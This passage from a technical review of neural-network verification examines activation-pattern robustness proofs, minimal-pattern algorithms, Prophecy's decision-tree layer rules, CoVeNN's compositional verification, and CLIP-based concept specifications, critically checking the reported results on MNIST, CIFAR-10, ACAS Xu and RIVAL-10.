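| Within 0.2, no pattern | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Within 0.2, pattern at δ = 1.0 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Within 0.2, pattern at δ = 0.99 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Any distance, pattern at δ = 0.99 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The proof in the last row needs no distance bound, so it establishes NAP robustness for the digit 1 over the whole input space. The proved pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test pictures of a 1, or 84 per cent. The looser pattern at δ = 1.0 covers 1,124, but its proof fails even when inputs are limited to within 0.2 of one picture.

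The paper reports no proof without a distance bound for any other digit. The team took seven pictures from the 2021 competition that each had a known misclassified neighbour, and added the patterns at δ = 0.99. Marabou then proved all seven robust at ε = 0.05 and six of them at ε = 0.3. The exception is a picture of a 9, because an input within 0.3 of it follows the pattern for 9 but the network reads it as a 4. This input refutes NAP robustness for 9 on that network, although the same method produced a provable pattern for the digit 1.

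Non-ambiguity depended on the threshold in a similar way. For any two digits, the team could construct an input that follows both patterns at δ = 1.0, but they proved that no such input exists at δ = 0.99.

They also tested a network of 2,568 ReLU neurons on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. No pattern exists at δ = 1.0 for this network, so they used lower thresholds, again on seven pictures with known misclassified neighbours. All of these proofs needed a distance bound. The table shows for how many of the seven pictures the proof succeeded.

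| δ | ε = 0.012 | ε = 0.024 | ε = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 6 | 5 | 3 |

The paper emphasises the three successes at ε = 0.12, ten times the usual bound. Each picture has 3,072 numbers, so a tenfold bound multiplies the volume of the surrounding box by 10^3072. But the proof covers only the inputs in the box that follow the pattern, and the paper does not report how many CIFAR-10 test pictures follow one. Each proof also rules out only one wrong label, the next in the dataset's list, and does not rule out the other eight.

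The low threshold also means that the property may hold only because it covers no cases. On MNIST, only 8 per cent of test images follow their own digit's pattern at δ = 0.9. If a photograph doesn't follow its class's pattern, there may be no nearby input that does. The paper does not report whether the seven photographs follow their classes' patterns.

### Minimal patterns

A mined pattern contains every neuron that passes the threshold, whether or not the proof needs it. In *Learning Minimal NAP Specifications for Neural Network Verification* (2024, revised 2025), Geng, Wang and colleagues therefore look for minimal patterns. A proved pattern is minimal if removing the constraint on any one of its neurons makes the proof fail. One network can have several minimal patterns of different sizes, so a minimal pattern is not necessarily the smallest.

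Their basic algorithm, Coarsen, works as follows.

1. Mine a pattern and ask the verifier to prove it. If the proof fails, stop, because a pattern with fewer requirements admits more inputs and would fail too.
2. Free one neuron and ask the verifier again.
3. If the proof still succeeds, leave the neuron free. If it fails, put the requirement back.
4. Go on to the next neuron until each has had one turn.

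For the air conditioner, Coarsen would start from "h1 on and h2 off". Freeing h1 leaves "h2 off", which also includes a room exactly at the dial setting. In that room y is 0 and the machine does not start, so Coarsen restores the constraint on h1. Freeing h2 leaves "h1 on", which is enough for the proof. One pass is enough because the pattern only gets looser. If freeing a neuron broke the proof early on, it would still break the proof at the end.

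In their experiments, Geng and colleagues limited each verifier call to five minutes and kept any neuron whose check timed out. The patterns may therefore contain a few neurons that they could have removed with a longer limit.

Coarsen is slow because it needs one verifier call per neuron, so Geng and colleagues also developed two faster methods. One of them, StochCoarsen, removes a random batch of neurons from the pattern at once. Suppose some set of s neurons is enough for the proof, and each neuron stays in the pattern with probability θ. Then all s remain with probability θ^s. Setting θ = e^(−1/s) makes this probability 1/e, or about 37 per cent, so at least that share of attempts should succeed. Since s is unknown in advance, the algorithm adjusts θ after each success or failure.

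OptAdvPrune starts from misclassified pictures that attack software produces by altering training examples. If such a picture lies within the distance that the property covers, it must violate at least one requirement of any provable pattern, or it would be a counterexample. OptAdvPrune keeps every neuron on which at least one of these pictures differs from the mined pattern, discards the rest, and only then calls the verifier.

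Geng and colleagues tested all three methods on two networks. The first has four layers of 32 neurons and classifies tumours from the Wisconsin breast-cancer data, and the second is the four-layer MNIST network. They used δ = 0.95 for the first and δ = 0.99 for the second. Coverage is the share of the class's test examples that follow the pattern.

| | Breast cancer, label 0: neurons | Verifier calls | Coverage | MNIST, digit 0: neurons | Verifier calls | Coverage |
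|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mined pattern | 102 | 1 | 81.4% | 751 | 1 | 71.5% |
| Coarsen | 31 | 102 | 95.3% | 480 | 751 | 98.8% |
| StochCoarsen | 42 | 47 | 92.3% | 532 | 33 | 93.0% |
| OptAdvPrune | 61 | 1 | 89.4% | 618 | 15 | 81.3% |

For the other breast-cancer label, Coarsen reduced the pattern from 93 neurons to 32 and raised coverage from 80.3 to 94.4 per cent. For the digit 1, it reduced the pattern from 745 neurons to 491 and raised coverage to 98.6 per cent. For the digit 4, it reduced the pattern from 712 neurons to 506 and raised coverage to 97.5 per cent. On MNIST, StochCoarsen gets most of the benefit with a small fraction of the calls. OptAdvPrune is less exact. On the breast-cancer network, it picked out 25 of the 31 neurons that Coarsen kept for label 0.

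The breast-cancer percentages come from a small test set. For label 0, they are consistent with 35 of 43 cases being covered before Coarsen and 41 after. The MNIST baseline for the digit 1 is puzzling, because the 2023 paper gives a coverage of 84 per cent at δ = 0.99 and the later paper gives 70 per cent for what it presents as the same baseline. The gain from Coarsen is large in both cases, but only half as large if the baseline is 84 per cent.

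A more serious uncertainty is whether these proofs needed a distance bound. Geng and colleagues accept a pattern as a specification if either NAP robustness or NAP-augmented robustness holds, and they give no ε for the breast-cancer or MNIST runs. If the proofs hold without a bound, the network provably classifies 98.8 per cent of the test zeros as 0. Otherwise, the proofs cover only inputs near some reference image, while the coverage figures count every test image that follows the pattern, regardless of distance.

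Geng and colleagues also estimate how much Coarsen enlarges the regions. They choose a central training example, extend a box from it in each direction until it leaves the region, and compare the box's volume before and after Coarsen. The volume grows by a factor of about 10^5 on the breast-cancer data and 10^8 for the digit 0. The coverage of test images is easier to interpret, because a box in 784 dimensions grows by a factor of 10^8 if each side becomes just 2.4 per cent longer.

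### Estimated patterns for VGG-19

VGG-19 is a much larger network that sorts photographs into the thousand ImageNet classes. Geng and colleagues considered patterns impossible to verify in a network of that size. They looked only at the 8,192 neurons in its fully connected layers, near the output, and used OptAdvPrune without the verifier to estimate which of those neurons matter. This produced patterns for five classes, which nobody has proved, with or without a distance bound.

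The estimates removed few neurons. For box turtles the pattern shrank from 1,978 neurons to 1,863 and coverage stayed at 39.4 per cent. For confectionery it shrank from 878 to 845, and the reported coverage fell from 33.8 to 23.1 per cent. This drop should be impossible if the smaller pattern is part of the larger one, because removing requirements can't exclude a picture that met all of them. Either one of the figures is wrong or the two patterns came from different runs.

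Geng and colleagues support their claim that the patterns are meaningful with images from Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of a photograph that most influenced the network's score. They blocked every fully connected neuron outside the pattern and generated the highlights again. The highlights hardly changed when they used the pattern of the correct class, but moved to different parts of the photograph when they used the pattern of another class. This suggests that the selected neurons carry much of the information behind the score for those photographs. But NAP robustness is a claim about every input that follows the pattern, so a few sample images are weak support for it.

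They also attacked the network, using two standard methods. With each method, they generated 100 misclassified versions of every photograph that the network classified correctly and that followed its class's pattern. None of these versions followed the pattern, so a monitor that checked for it would have caught them all. But the attacks were designed to change the label, and an attacker who knew the pattern could look for a misclassified picture that follows it. The counterexample for the digit 9 shows that such pictures can exist even for a mined pattern with its full set of neurons.

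### Is a proved pattern a definition of the class?

According to *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, the proved pattern for the digit 1 serves, to some extent, as a "reasonable machine-checkable definition of digit 1". An earlier version of the paper used "candidate" instead of "reasonable".

The pattern is machine-checkable, since a program can run a picture through the network and compare the neuron states with the list. But the theorem establishes only that this network gives its highest score to the label 1 whenever these neurons are in these states. It doesn't establish that the picture shows a 1. If someone swapped the labels 1 and 7 throughout MNIST before training, the network would learn just as well, and the mining algorithm would find a pattern for "1" among the pictures of sevens. A verifier could then prove that this pattern guarantees the label 1, even though it picks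 out sevens.

Treating the proof as evidence that the network is right would be circular, because the network supplies both the condition in the formula and the answer that the verifier compares with it. Information about what the pictures actually show comes only from the labels that people gave them, which determine the examples used for training and mining.

People also have to judge images whose labels are disputed. The paper shows several misclassified test images that follow the pattern for the digit the network predicted, and argues that their labels are wrong. One is labelled 7, but the caption says the verified pattern identifies it as a 1. (By the paper's count, no image labelled as another digit follows that pattern at δ = 0.99, so the caption may refer to the unproved pattern at δ = 1.0.) The labels may well be wrong, but the team had to look at the images to conclude this. The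 pattern can't show whether the label or the network is right, because it comes from that network.

Counterexamples also need human inspection. The team notes that a large neighbourhood contains both "garbage and good images". A counterexample that looks like a proper picture of its class exposes a fault in the network. If it looks like noise, the team would refine the pattern instead.

Geng and colleagues argue for activation patterns on the grounds that minimal patterns generalise well to new data from the same source. They mined the pattern for the digit 1 from training pictures alone, and it covers 84 per cent of the test pictures of a 1. By comparison, they found that local neighbourhoods cover no MNIST test images, even at ε = 0.2.

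The test results are good evidence that the patterns match the classes. At δ = 0.99, 959 test pictures follow the pattern for 1, and none of the 8,865 test pictures of other digits does. If new pictures resemble the test pictures, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of those that follow the pattern will have another label. But this evidence comes from counting labelled pictures and would be just as strong without a verifier.

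NAP robustness also differs from local robustness in how it covers unseen pictures. An engineer can tell whether a local robustness proof covers an altered picture by measuring the picture's distance from the original, without running the network. To find out whether a new picture follows an activation pattern, the engineer has to run the network, which also produces the label, so NAP robustness adds nothing to what the engineer already knows about that one picture's label.

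A pattern can still be useful as a filter. At δ = 0.99, 7,839 test images follow some digit's pattern, and 7,815 of them (99.7 per cent) have the matching label. A system could accept the images that follow a pattern and refer the remaining fifth to a person. The augmented property can also add a guarantee about inputs near an accepted image, as long as they also follow the pattern.

*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the work on minimal patterns, presents the same three methods. The 2024 version suggests two improvements to the patterns. First, they could record more than whether each neuron is on or off, which may be too coarse because neurons take values in different ranges for different classes. Second, they could be translated into a form that people can read, which Geng and colleagues expect to be easier for small patterns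 but leave to future research. Without such a translation, no expert can judge whether 480 neuron states are the right condition for a zero, and the list may lose its meaning as soon as somebody retrains the network.

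## Rules learned from one layer, and how they help prove input-output properties

Decision trees produce much shorter rules than the patterns in the previous section, which involve hundreds of neurons. A decision tree tests one neuron at a time, chooses each test based on the earlier results, and stops when the results are enough to predict the output. Gopinath and colleagues introduced this method in 2019, and *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool that automates it. The rules are layer properties, in which a condition on the neurons of one layer implies a stated output. An engineer can use such a rule as a specification, as with an activation pattern, or as an intermediate step in proving an input-output property.

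### How Prophecy learns a rule

The 2019 paper illustrates the method with a small network that has two inputs and two classes:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
g1 = ReLU(0.5·h1 − 0.2·h2)
g2 = ReLU(−0.5·h1 + 0.1·h2)
y1 = g1 − g2
y2 = g2 − g1

The postcondition is that the network chooses class 1, which means y1 > y2. Prophecy looks for a precondition in six steps.

1. Run a set of examples through the network and record the neurons of one layer, here h1 and h2.
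2. Mark each example true or false, depending on whether its output satisfies the postcondition.
3. Fit a decision tree that predicts these marks from the neurons.
4. Read each path from the top of the tree to a leaf as a rule, and keep only the pure paths, whose examples all have the same mark.
5. Test the rules on held-out examples.
6. Ask a verifier to prove them.

| Input (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | y1 > y2? |
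|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | on | off | true |
| (1, −1) | on | off | true |
| (1, 0) | on | on | true |
| (4, 3) | on | on | false |
| (0, 1) | off | on | false |

"h1 on, h2 off" occurs twice and is marked true both times, so it becomes a rule with a support of two examples. "Both on" is marked true once and false once, so it gives no rule. If h2 is off, g1 equals 0.5·h1 and g2 is 0. Since h1 is on, y1 is above zero and y2 is below zero, which proves the rule. The two examples suggested a rule that covers infinitely many inputs, namely all those with x1 > x2 and x1 + x2 ≤ 0.

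The 2019 rules used only on/off states. The 2025 tool can also learn thresholds, such as "neuron 5 is above 2202.6", and it uses Marabou for the proofs. For each rule, it reports the confidence on held-out data, which it calls "precision", and the recall, the share of examples with the desired outcome that satisfy the rule's precondition.

The user chooses the postcondition, which can be that the network predicts a certain label, that its prediction is correct, or anything else the user can mark true or false for each example. Correctness is hard to verify because nobody knows the right answer for every input a rule covers. In an example on predicting aerofoil noise, Gopinath and colleagues learned a rule for outputs within 0.192 of the measured value. For the proof, they used a weaker requirement, that the output stay within 0.192 of the range of outputs on the training examples that satisfy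 the rule. According to NASA's public code repository, *DNN-Prophecy*, the software cannot assess how accurate its rules are in the user's field.

### What happens when a proof fails

When the verifier found a counterexample, Gopinath and colleagues (2019) made the pattern stricter by including all the remaining neurons in the layer that had the same state for every supporting example. If the proof failed again, they fixed the whole layer to the states of a single example, and if that failed too, they discarded the pattern.

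The 2025 tool shrinks a region of numerical values instead. It takes the rule with the highest support for a label and collects the training inputs that satisfy that rule. It then makes up to three attempts.

1. It limits every input and every neuron of the layer to the range found among those training inputs. For each other label, Marabou searches within these limits for an input that gives that label a higher score.
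2. If a search finds a counterexample or times out, the tool fixes the layer's neurons at their values for one training input and tries the remaining labels again.
3. If that fails, it fixes the input as well. Only one input is left, and the network is already known to give it the right label, so the proof must succeed.

The procedure always ends in a proof of something, so users need to know which attempt succeeded. Even a proof from the first attempt covers fewer inputs than the rule, which sets no limits on the input. If a pixel is blank in all the supporting training images, the proof covers only images where that pixel is blank, so an image with a grey speck there can satisfy the rule but fall outside the proof.

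### Rules for handwritten digits

Gopinath and colleagues demonstrate the tool on an MNIST network whose last two layers have 32 and 10 neurons. They give three example rules, all with 100 per cent confidence on the training images.

| Predicted outcome | Layer and type of condition | Supporting training images | Test confidence | Test recall | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly read as 5 | 10 neurons, thresholds | 4,332 | 100% | 78.18% | All nine other labels ruled out in 15 seconds |
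| Correctly read as 2 | 32 neurons, on/off | 917 | 94.66% | 18.44% | Six of nine ruled out, three timeouts |
| Misread | 32 neurons, thresholds | 54 | 80% | 30% | None reported |

The rule for 5 looks by far the best, but it sits on the network's last layer, which has one neuron for each digit. The values of these neurons are presumably the scores that decide the label. The rule requires neuron 5 to be above 2202.6 and sets an upper limit for each of the others. The limit for neuron 9 is 2664, and the next highest, for neuron 3, is 1778.3. Anyone comparing these numbers can see that 5 outscores every digit except 9, so the verifier had only one comparison left to settle. (The paper prints the proved inequality the wrong way round.)

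The rule therefore nearly restates the prediction, since the network answers 5 when the score for 5 is high and the other scores are lower. Gopinath and colleagues warned in 2019 that rules from a layer too close to the output can be uninteresting. The rule still misses more than a fifth of the fives that the network classifies correctly, because a decision tree compares each neuron with a fixed number and can't express "higher than all the others".

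The rule for 2 uses the layer before and is more informative, but it covers fewer than a fifth of the twos. About one in nineteen test images that satisfy it is an exception. Some exceptions may be other digits that the network misread as a 2, which would not contradict a rule about the predicted label. But if the network gave any of them a label other than 2, that image is a counterexample, and only a narrower version of the rule could be proved. On the region defined by the training images, Marabou ruled out the labels 4 to 9 and timed out on 0, 1 and 3. The whole process took 20 minutes.

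An unproved rule can still save computing time. In 2019 Gopinath and colleagues learned rules from an early layer of 4,608 neurons in an MNIST network with eight hidden layers. When an image satisfied a rule that had at least 98 per cent confidence on validation data, they returned the rule's label and skipped the remaining layers. This reduced running time by 22 per cent and lowered accuracy from 99.43 to 99.03 per cent.

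### A test on CLIP

Gopinath and colleagues also tried Prophecy on a much larger model, CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP can classify a picture by choosing the best caption from a list, and it classified 98.12 per cent of 5,173 pictures of cars and trucks correctly. The team took 400 of the pictures it got right and the 97 it got wrong, recorded 263,168 values from one layer for each picture, and learned rules to tell the two groups apart.

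| Predicted outcome | Neurons in the rule | Training confidence | Test confidence | Test recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP is right | 6 | 100% | 66.99% | 69.00% |
| CLIP is wrong | 3 | 100% | 36.36% | 8.16% |

The percentages are consistent with a test set of 149 pictures, of which CLIP classified 100 correctly and 49 incorrectly. If so, CLIP correctly classified 69 of the 103 pictures that satisfied the first rule. That is 67 per cent, the same as in the whole test set, so picking pictures at random would have done as well. CLIP misclassified 4 of the 11 pictures that satisfied the second rule, or 36 per cent, compared with 33 per cent in the whole test set.

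These results don't support Gopinath and colleagues' claim that the rules "show potential". There were apparently 348 training pictures and more than 700 times as many neurons, so a tree can easily find a few neurons that separate the training pictures by chance.

In a further experiment, they split the pictures into four groups: cars classified correctly, cars classified incorrectly, and the same for trucks. The rule for correctly classified cars reached 59 per cent confidence on test data, above that group's share of about 34 per cent. However, the rule may have detected cars whether or not they were classified correctly. By the same reconstruction, 50 of the 71 cars in the test set were classified correctly, so a rule that picked out every car and nothing else would have reached 70 per cent. The team did not try to prove any of the CLIP rules.

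### Rules for the collision-avoidance network

Prophecy found better rules in one of the ACAS Xu networks, the one for a previous advisory of "clear of conflict" and no time left until loss of vertical separation. It learned rules for each hidden layer from 384,221 labelled inputs, taking about 45 seconds per layer. One fifth-layer rule for "clear of conflict" has a support of about 109,000 inputs, more than a quarter of the data.

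The rules for turn advisories tend to cover far fewer inputs. For "weak left", the same layer produced 776 rules that together cover 3,742 inputs, fewer than five each on average. The rules for the other three turns average between 7 and 15 inputs each. A layer rule can thus summarise many of the situations in which the network advises no turn, but there seems to be no comparably short description of when it advises one.

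Gopinath and colleagues also translated some internal conditions back into inputs. If a pattern fixes the state of every neuron up to some layer, each of those neurons contributes one linear inequality in the inputs. Standard software can find a box (a range for each input) in which all the inequalities hold. Any rule proved for the pattern also holds in the box, which is described using only the inputs. The team proved 3,600 such patterns for "clear of conflict", taking about a minute each. In one of the resulting boxes, the intruder is 31,900 to 37,976 feet away and 96 to 144 degrees to the left, and the aircraft itself is flying at 414 to 507 feet per second.

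The team reports that domain experts validated some of these statements as new properties of the network. But the boxes are thin, and this one also requires the intruder to fly at exactly 300 feet per second on a relative heading of exactly −2.83 radians. Sixteen of the twenty boxes in the paper's appendix, at least as printed, allow only one heading value, so in practice almost no encounter would fall inside one of them.

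### Proving an input-output property in two steps

A layer condition is more useful as a stepping stone. Suppose an engineer wants to prove "A implies B", where A concerns only the inputs and B only the output. If σ is a condition on one hidden layer, it is enough to prove two statements:

A implies σ, and σ implies B.

Proving that every input in A satisfies σ requires only the layers up to the one σ refers to, and proving that σ guarantees B can often be done with the later layers alone. Each proof is usually easier than proving the whole property at once. σ has to be loose enough for every input in A to satisfy it, yet strict enough to guarantee B.

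For the air conditioner, A is "the room is at least one degree warmer than the dial setting", B is "y is above zero", and σ can be "h1 on and h2 off". The earlier proof of the temperature rule showed that A implies σ, and the neuron rule is that σ implies B. After the swap of the two neurons, σ can instead be "h1 off and h2 on".

An expert reviewing the result has to judge only A and B. Nobody needs to know what σ means, because a badly chosen σ can make the proof fail but can't make a false statement provable. When engineers replace the network, they can discard σ and look for another.

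Gopinath and colleagues tested this method in 2019 on three properties of the same ACAS Xu network. Each requires the advisory "clear of conflict" in a certain situation. (The published paper defined all three incorrectly, and a later version corrected them.)

| Situation | Direct proof | Proof using layer patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder at least 36,000 feet away, to the left or behind, flying the opposite way | 31 minutes | 5 + 2 minutes |
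| Intruder at least 12,000 feet away, on either side or behind, flying the opposite way | none within 12 hours | 1 hour, then up to 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Intruder at least 55,947.691 feet away and much slower | 5 hours | 6 minutes, then up to 1 hour 30 minutes |

Only the proof for the 36,000-foot case follows the two-step scheme. The team found 195 training inputs in that region with the advisory "clear of conflict", and all of them satisfied the large rule from the fifth layer. The rule was too loose to guarantee the advisory, so the team strengthened it until it constrained 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. The verifier then proved in five minutes that the stronger condition implies "clear of conflict", and in two minutes that every input in the region satisfies it. So those 48 neurons keep the same state throughout the region. Together, the two proofs took less than a quarter of the time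 the direct proof took, not counting the time to learn the rule.

In the other two cases, no single pattern covered the whole region. The best was again the fifth-layer rule, which covered 5,276 of 7,618 training inputs for the 12,000-foot case and 256 of 441 for the slow intruder. The team therefore used it to divide the problem. For each training input that satisfied the rule, they took the states of all neurons up to the fifth layer and proved B for the part of A that produces those states. They then cut the rest of A into pieces and checked each directly.

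These later proofs ran in parallel, and the table's times for the remaining pieces are those of the slowest job. The paper doesn't give the total computing time, so part of the gain may come from using more processors. The internal patterns helped decide where to cut, but they were no longer a middle step between A and B.

All these timings are also out of date, and verifiers no longer need to split the proof for a network with 300 neurons. The 12,000-foot case is property 6 in the table of ten ACAS Xu properties above. The verifiers that solved the whole ACAS Xu set in the competition Ladner and colleagues describe did not need a learned layer rule for it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists many ACAS Xu proofs that took between one second and one minute.

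### Computing the internal condition instead of learning it

On larger networks, verifiers can run out of memory before they reach their time limit. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (NeurIPS 2025) describes CoVeNN, a program that cuts a network into two or more consecutive parts and gives them to an existing verifier one after another. The condition between two parts is a range of values for each neuron at the cut. CoVeNN finds these ranges without training examples and chooses the cuts automatically.

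In the paper's example, the inputs satisfy −2 ≤ x1 ≤ 2 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1, the required output is y1 > y2, and two neurons lie at the cut.

1. The verifier computes ranges that are certain to contain every possible value: −5 to 5 for one neuron and −10 to 10 for the other. With ranges this wide, the proof for the second part of the network fails.
2. CoVeNN searches for inputs that push the two neurons as low and as high as possible, and finds values from −2 to 2 and from −4 to 4. These ranges may be too narrow, since the search can miss extreme cases.
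3. It proposes ranges in between, −3 to 3 and −5 to 5, and asks the verifier to prove them for the first part of the network.
4. The verifier can't prove them, but the bounds it computes in the attempt do establish −4 to 4 and −7 to 7.
5. With these ranges the proof for the second part succeeds, and so the whole property holds.

The evaluation used 7 networks with 20 robustness properties each, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, and a time limit of one hour per problem.

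| Verifier | Properties proved, of 140 |
|---|---|
| CoVeNN with NeuralSAT | 95 |
| CoVeNN with α,β-CROWN | 59 |
| CoVeNN with NeuralSAT, without tightening the ranges | 45 |
| NeuralSAT alone | 14 |
| α,β-CROWN alone | 11 |

The largest network had 110 layers and about a million neurons. CoVeNN cut it into three parts and proved 13 of its 20 properties, while neither verifier proved any on its own. The smallest image classifier fitted into memory whole, so CoVeNN did not cut it and proved 11 properties, the same number as NeuralSAT alone. This suggests that much of the advantage comes from saving memory. Tightening the ranges also helped, mainly on networks that compress and reconstruct images. On the basic network of this type, it raised the number of proofs from 3 to 20.

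The paper criticises the 2019 version of Prophecy for relying on training data, on/off states and a single layer chosen by hand. Prophecy has since added thresholds but still needs examples. Its rules are short enough for a person to inspect, and related work uses them to look for features that people have named. CoVeNN's ranges, by contrast, cover every neuron at a cut and are used only for the current proof. CoVeNN also cannot refute a property. It returns "unknown" if the ranges remain too wide after four rounds of tightening or if it reaches the one-hour limit.

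## Properties written in human concepts

An engineer may want to prove that a driving network never advises a hard left turn when the road bends sharply to the right. The postcondition is easy to write because the advice is a few numbers, but the precondition would have to define which combinations of possibly millions of pixel values show a road bending sharply right. Cheng, Huang and colleagues studied this rule on a network developed by Audi in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2020), and they consider such a definition practically impossible. If the precondition instead lets every pixel take any value, the verifier always finds counterexamples, but experts reject them because they are images without textures that look nothing like what a camera would record.

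A formula can instead include the phrase "the road bends right", along with a function that decides when the phrase applies. Any proof then depends on that function.

### The language Con_spec

Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, present a language for such rules called Con_spec. It has two basic statements about a picture x:

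- predict(x, c): the network assigns x to class c.
- >(x, con1, con2): the concept con1 is more strongly present in x than con2. This is a strength predicate, which they usually shorten to con1 > con2.

Users combine these statements with "and", "or" and "not", which also gives them "if ... then". A typical specification is

predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears.

A rule can require wheels to be more strongly present than ears whenever the network answers "truck". Mangal and colleagues regard this as a check that the network gives that answer for the right reasons. A rule can also restrict the answer based on which concepts are present, such as "if the picture has ears, the network must not answer 'truck'".

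For rules of the second kind, Mangal and colleagues define hasCon(x, con), which is true if con is stronger in x than every other concept on the list. Their first example begins "if the picture has metallic and has wheels", which requires metallic and wheels each to be stronger than the other. No picture can meet that condition, so every network would satisfy the rule. In practice, they avoid the problem by comparing a concept only with concepts that are irrelevant to the picture, but someone has to decide which concepts are irrelevant.

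A Con_spec formula is true or false only relative to a network f, a picture x and a concept representation map, written rep, which assigns each concept a function from pictures to numbers. The predicate wheels > ears is true of x if rep(wheels)(x) is greater than rep(ears)(x). A network satisfies a specification over a set of pictures B if the formula is true for every picture in B.

The formula contains only the names of classes and concepts, so it is network-independent. But two engineers who use different maps can prove different things with the same formula.

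### How a picture gets a score for "wheels"

Mangal and colleagues build their map with CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. Its image encoder and text encoder each produce a list of 512 numbers called an embedding. CLIP was trained so that the embeddings of a picture and its caption point in similar directions. The usual measure of how closely two embeddings align is cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

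To find a direction for "wheels" without labeling any pictures, the team inserts the word into 69 caption templates, such as "a photo containing a ...", runs the captions through the text encoder and averages the results.

Mangal and colleagues compute the score for "wheels" from the tested network's own internal values. The cosine similarity between this direction and CLIP's own embedding of the picture would be the same whichever network is under test, so both the formula and its meaning would be network-independent. They do not use this score because a verifier would then have to analyse CLIP's large image encoder together with the tested network.

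They divide that network into an encoder, which turns the picture into an embedding, and a head, which turns the embedding into class scores. Then they fit an affine map, Mz + d, that converts the network's embedding of a picture into CLIP's embedding of the same picture as closely as possible. M is a table of weights and d a list of constants, chosen to minimise the average over the training pictures of

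‖M·f_enc(x) + d − g(x)‖²,

where f_enc is the network's encoder and g is CLIP's image encoder. The score becomes

rep(wheels)(x) = cos(M·f_enc(x) + d, direction of "wheels").

Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues introduced the technique in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (2023). They allowed only affine maps because a more flexible function might change the meaning of what it converts. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses the same kind of map to describe a classifier's decisions in words.

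Moayeri and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.8 when they used the converted embeddings to predict which attributes a picture has. This means that a random picture with an attribute outscored a random picture without it about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A strength predicate instead compares two concepts in one picture, which this test does not measure. If the direction for "metallic" is closer to photographs in general than the direction for "tail" is, metallic > tail will hold too often.

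A related problem is that CLIP's picture embeddings and text embeddings lie in separate regions. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by subtracting an average from each kind of embedding before comparing them. The 2024 definition has no such correction.

The formula and the directions for the concepts can stay the same when engineers replace the tested network. But M and d are specific to the old network's embedding, so the new network needs its own map and a new proof.

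### Why the verifier can ignore the encoder

With this map, the network's answer and every concept score depend on the picture only through its embedding, so two pictures with the same embedding satisfy the same formulas. Mangal and colleagues use this to prove that a network satisfies a specification over a set of pictures if and only if its head satisfies the specification over the embeddings of those pictures.

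In the case study, the head is a single linear layer. A solver looks for a counterexample to "predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears" by searching for 512 numbers w that meet four conditions.

1. Each number lies within its permitted range.
2. The head gives "truck" at least as high a score as every other class.
3. z = Mw + d.
4. z has a larger product with the direction of "ears" than with the direction of "wheels", where both directions have length 1.

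Cosine similarity would also divide both sides of the fourth condition by the length of z, which is not a linear operation. The divisor is the same on both sides, so it cancels and leaves linear arithmetic. The solver needed at most a few seconds per specification.

Whether the rule holds depends heavily on the permitted ranges. Suppose that an embedding has only two numbers, w1 and w2, that the map leaves them unchanged, and that "wheels" points along the first and "ears" along the second. Let the truck score be w1 + 1 and the cat score be w2. At (2, 2.5), the network outputs "truck", with a score of 3 against 2.5, although ears are stronger than wheels, so the rule is false in general. But if w1 lies between 3 and 5 and w2 between 0 and 2, wheels are always stronger and the rule holds.

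The theorem is about the embeddings of actual pictures, but nobody has a formula for that set, so the solver searches a box that limits each coordinate to a range. A proof for the box covers every picture whose embedding falls inside it, but a counterexample may be a list of numbers that no picture produces.

### 522 predicates for ten classes

The case study uses RIVAL-10, a collection of about 26,000 photographs in ten classes. People marked which of 18 attributes each photograph shows. Mangal and colleagues counted an attribute as relevant to a class if more than 70 per cent of the training photographs in that class had it, then paired every relevant attribute with every irrelevant one. Trucks have 6 relevant attributes and 12 irrelevant ones, which gives 72 predicates, such as wheels > wings.

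*Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025) continues the work with the same kind of network and lists the relevant concepts for every class. These lists yield 522 predicates in total, the same number that Mangal and colleagues report.

| Class | Relevant concepts | Predicates |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | wheels, text, metallic, rectangular, long, tall | 72 |
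| Car | wheels, metallic, rectangular | 45 |
| Plane | wings, metallic, long, tall | 56 |
| Ship | metallic, rectangular, wet, long, tall | 65 |
| Cat | ears, coloured eyes, hairy | 45 |
| Dog | long snout, floppy ears, ears, hairy | 56 |
| Equine | long snout, ears, tail, mane, hairy | 65 |
| Deer | long snout, horns, ears, hairy | 56 |
| Frog | wet | 17 |
| Bird | wings, beak, patterned | 45 |

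Anyone can read these rules and object to them, for example by pointing out that a frog may be dry. The team derived the rules from the annotations but expects domain experts to supply them in practice.

Mangal and colleagues reason that with an ideal map, every sensible predicate for a class would hold on every picture of that class. The 70 per cent threshold for relevance doesn't support this, because up to 30 per cent of the truck pictures may show no text, and there is no reason to expect text > tail to hold for them. An attribute that appears in 69 per cent of a class's pictures also counts as irrelevant.

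The tested network is a ResNet18, a common image classifier, with an accuracy of 96.73 per cent on the test pictures, compared with 98.79 per cent for CLIP. The affine map between them has an R² of 0.786 on test data, so it accounts for about 79 per cent of the variation in CLIP's embeddings.

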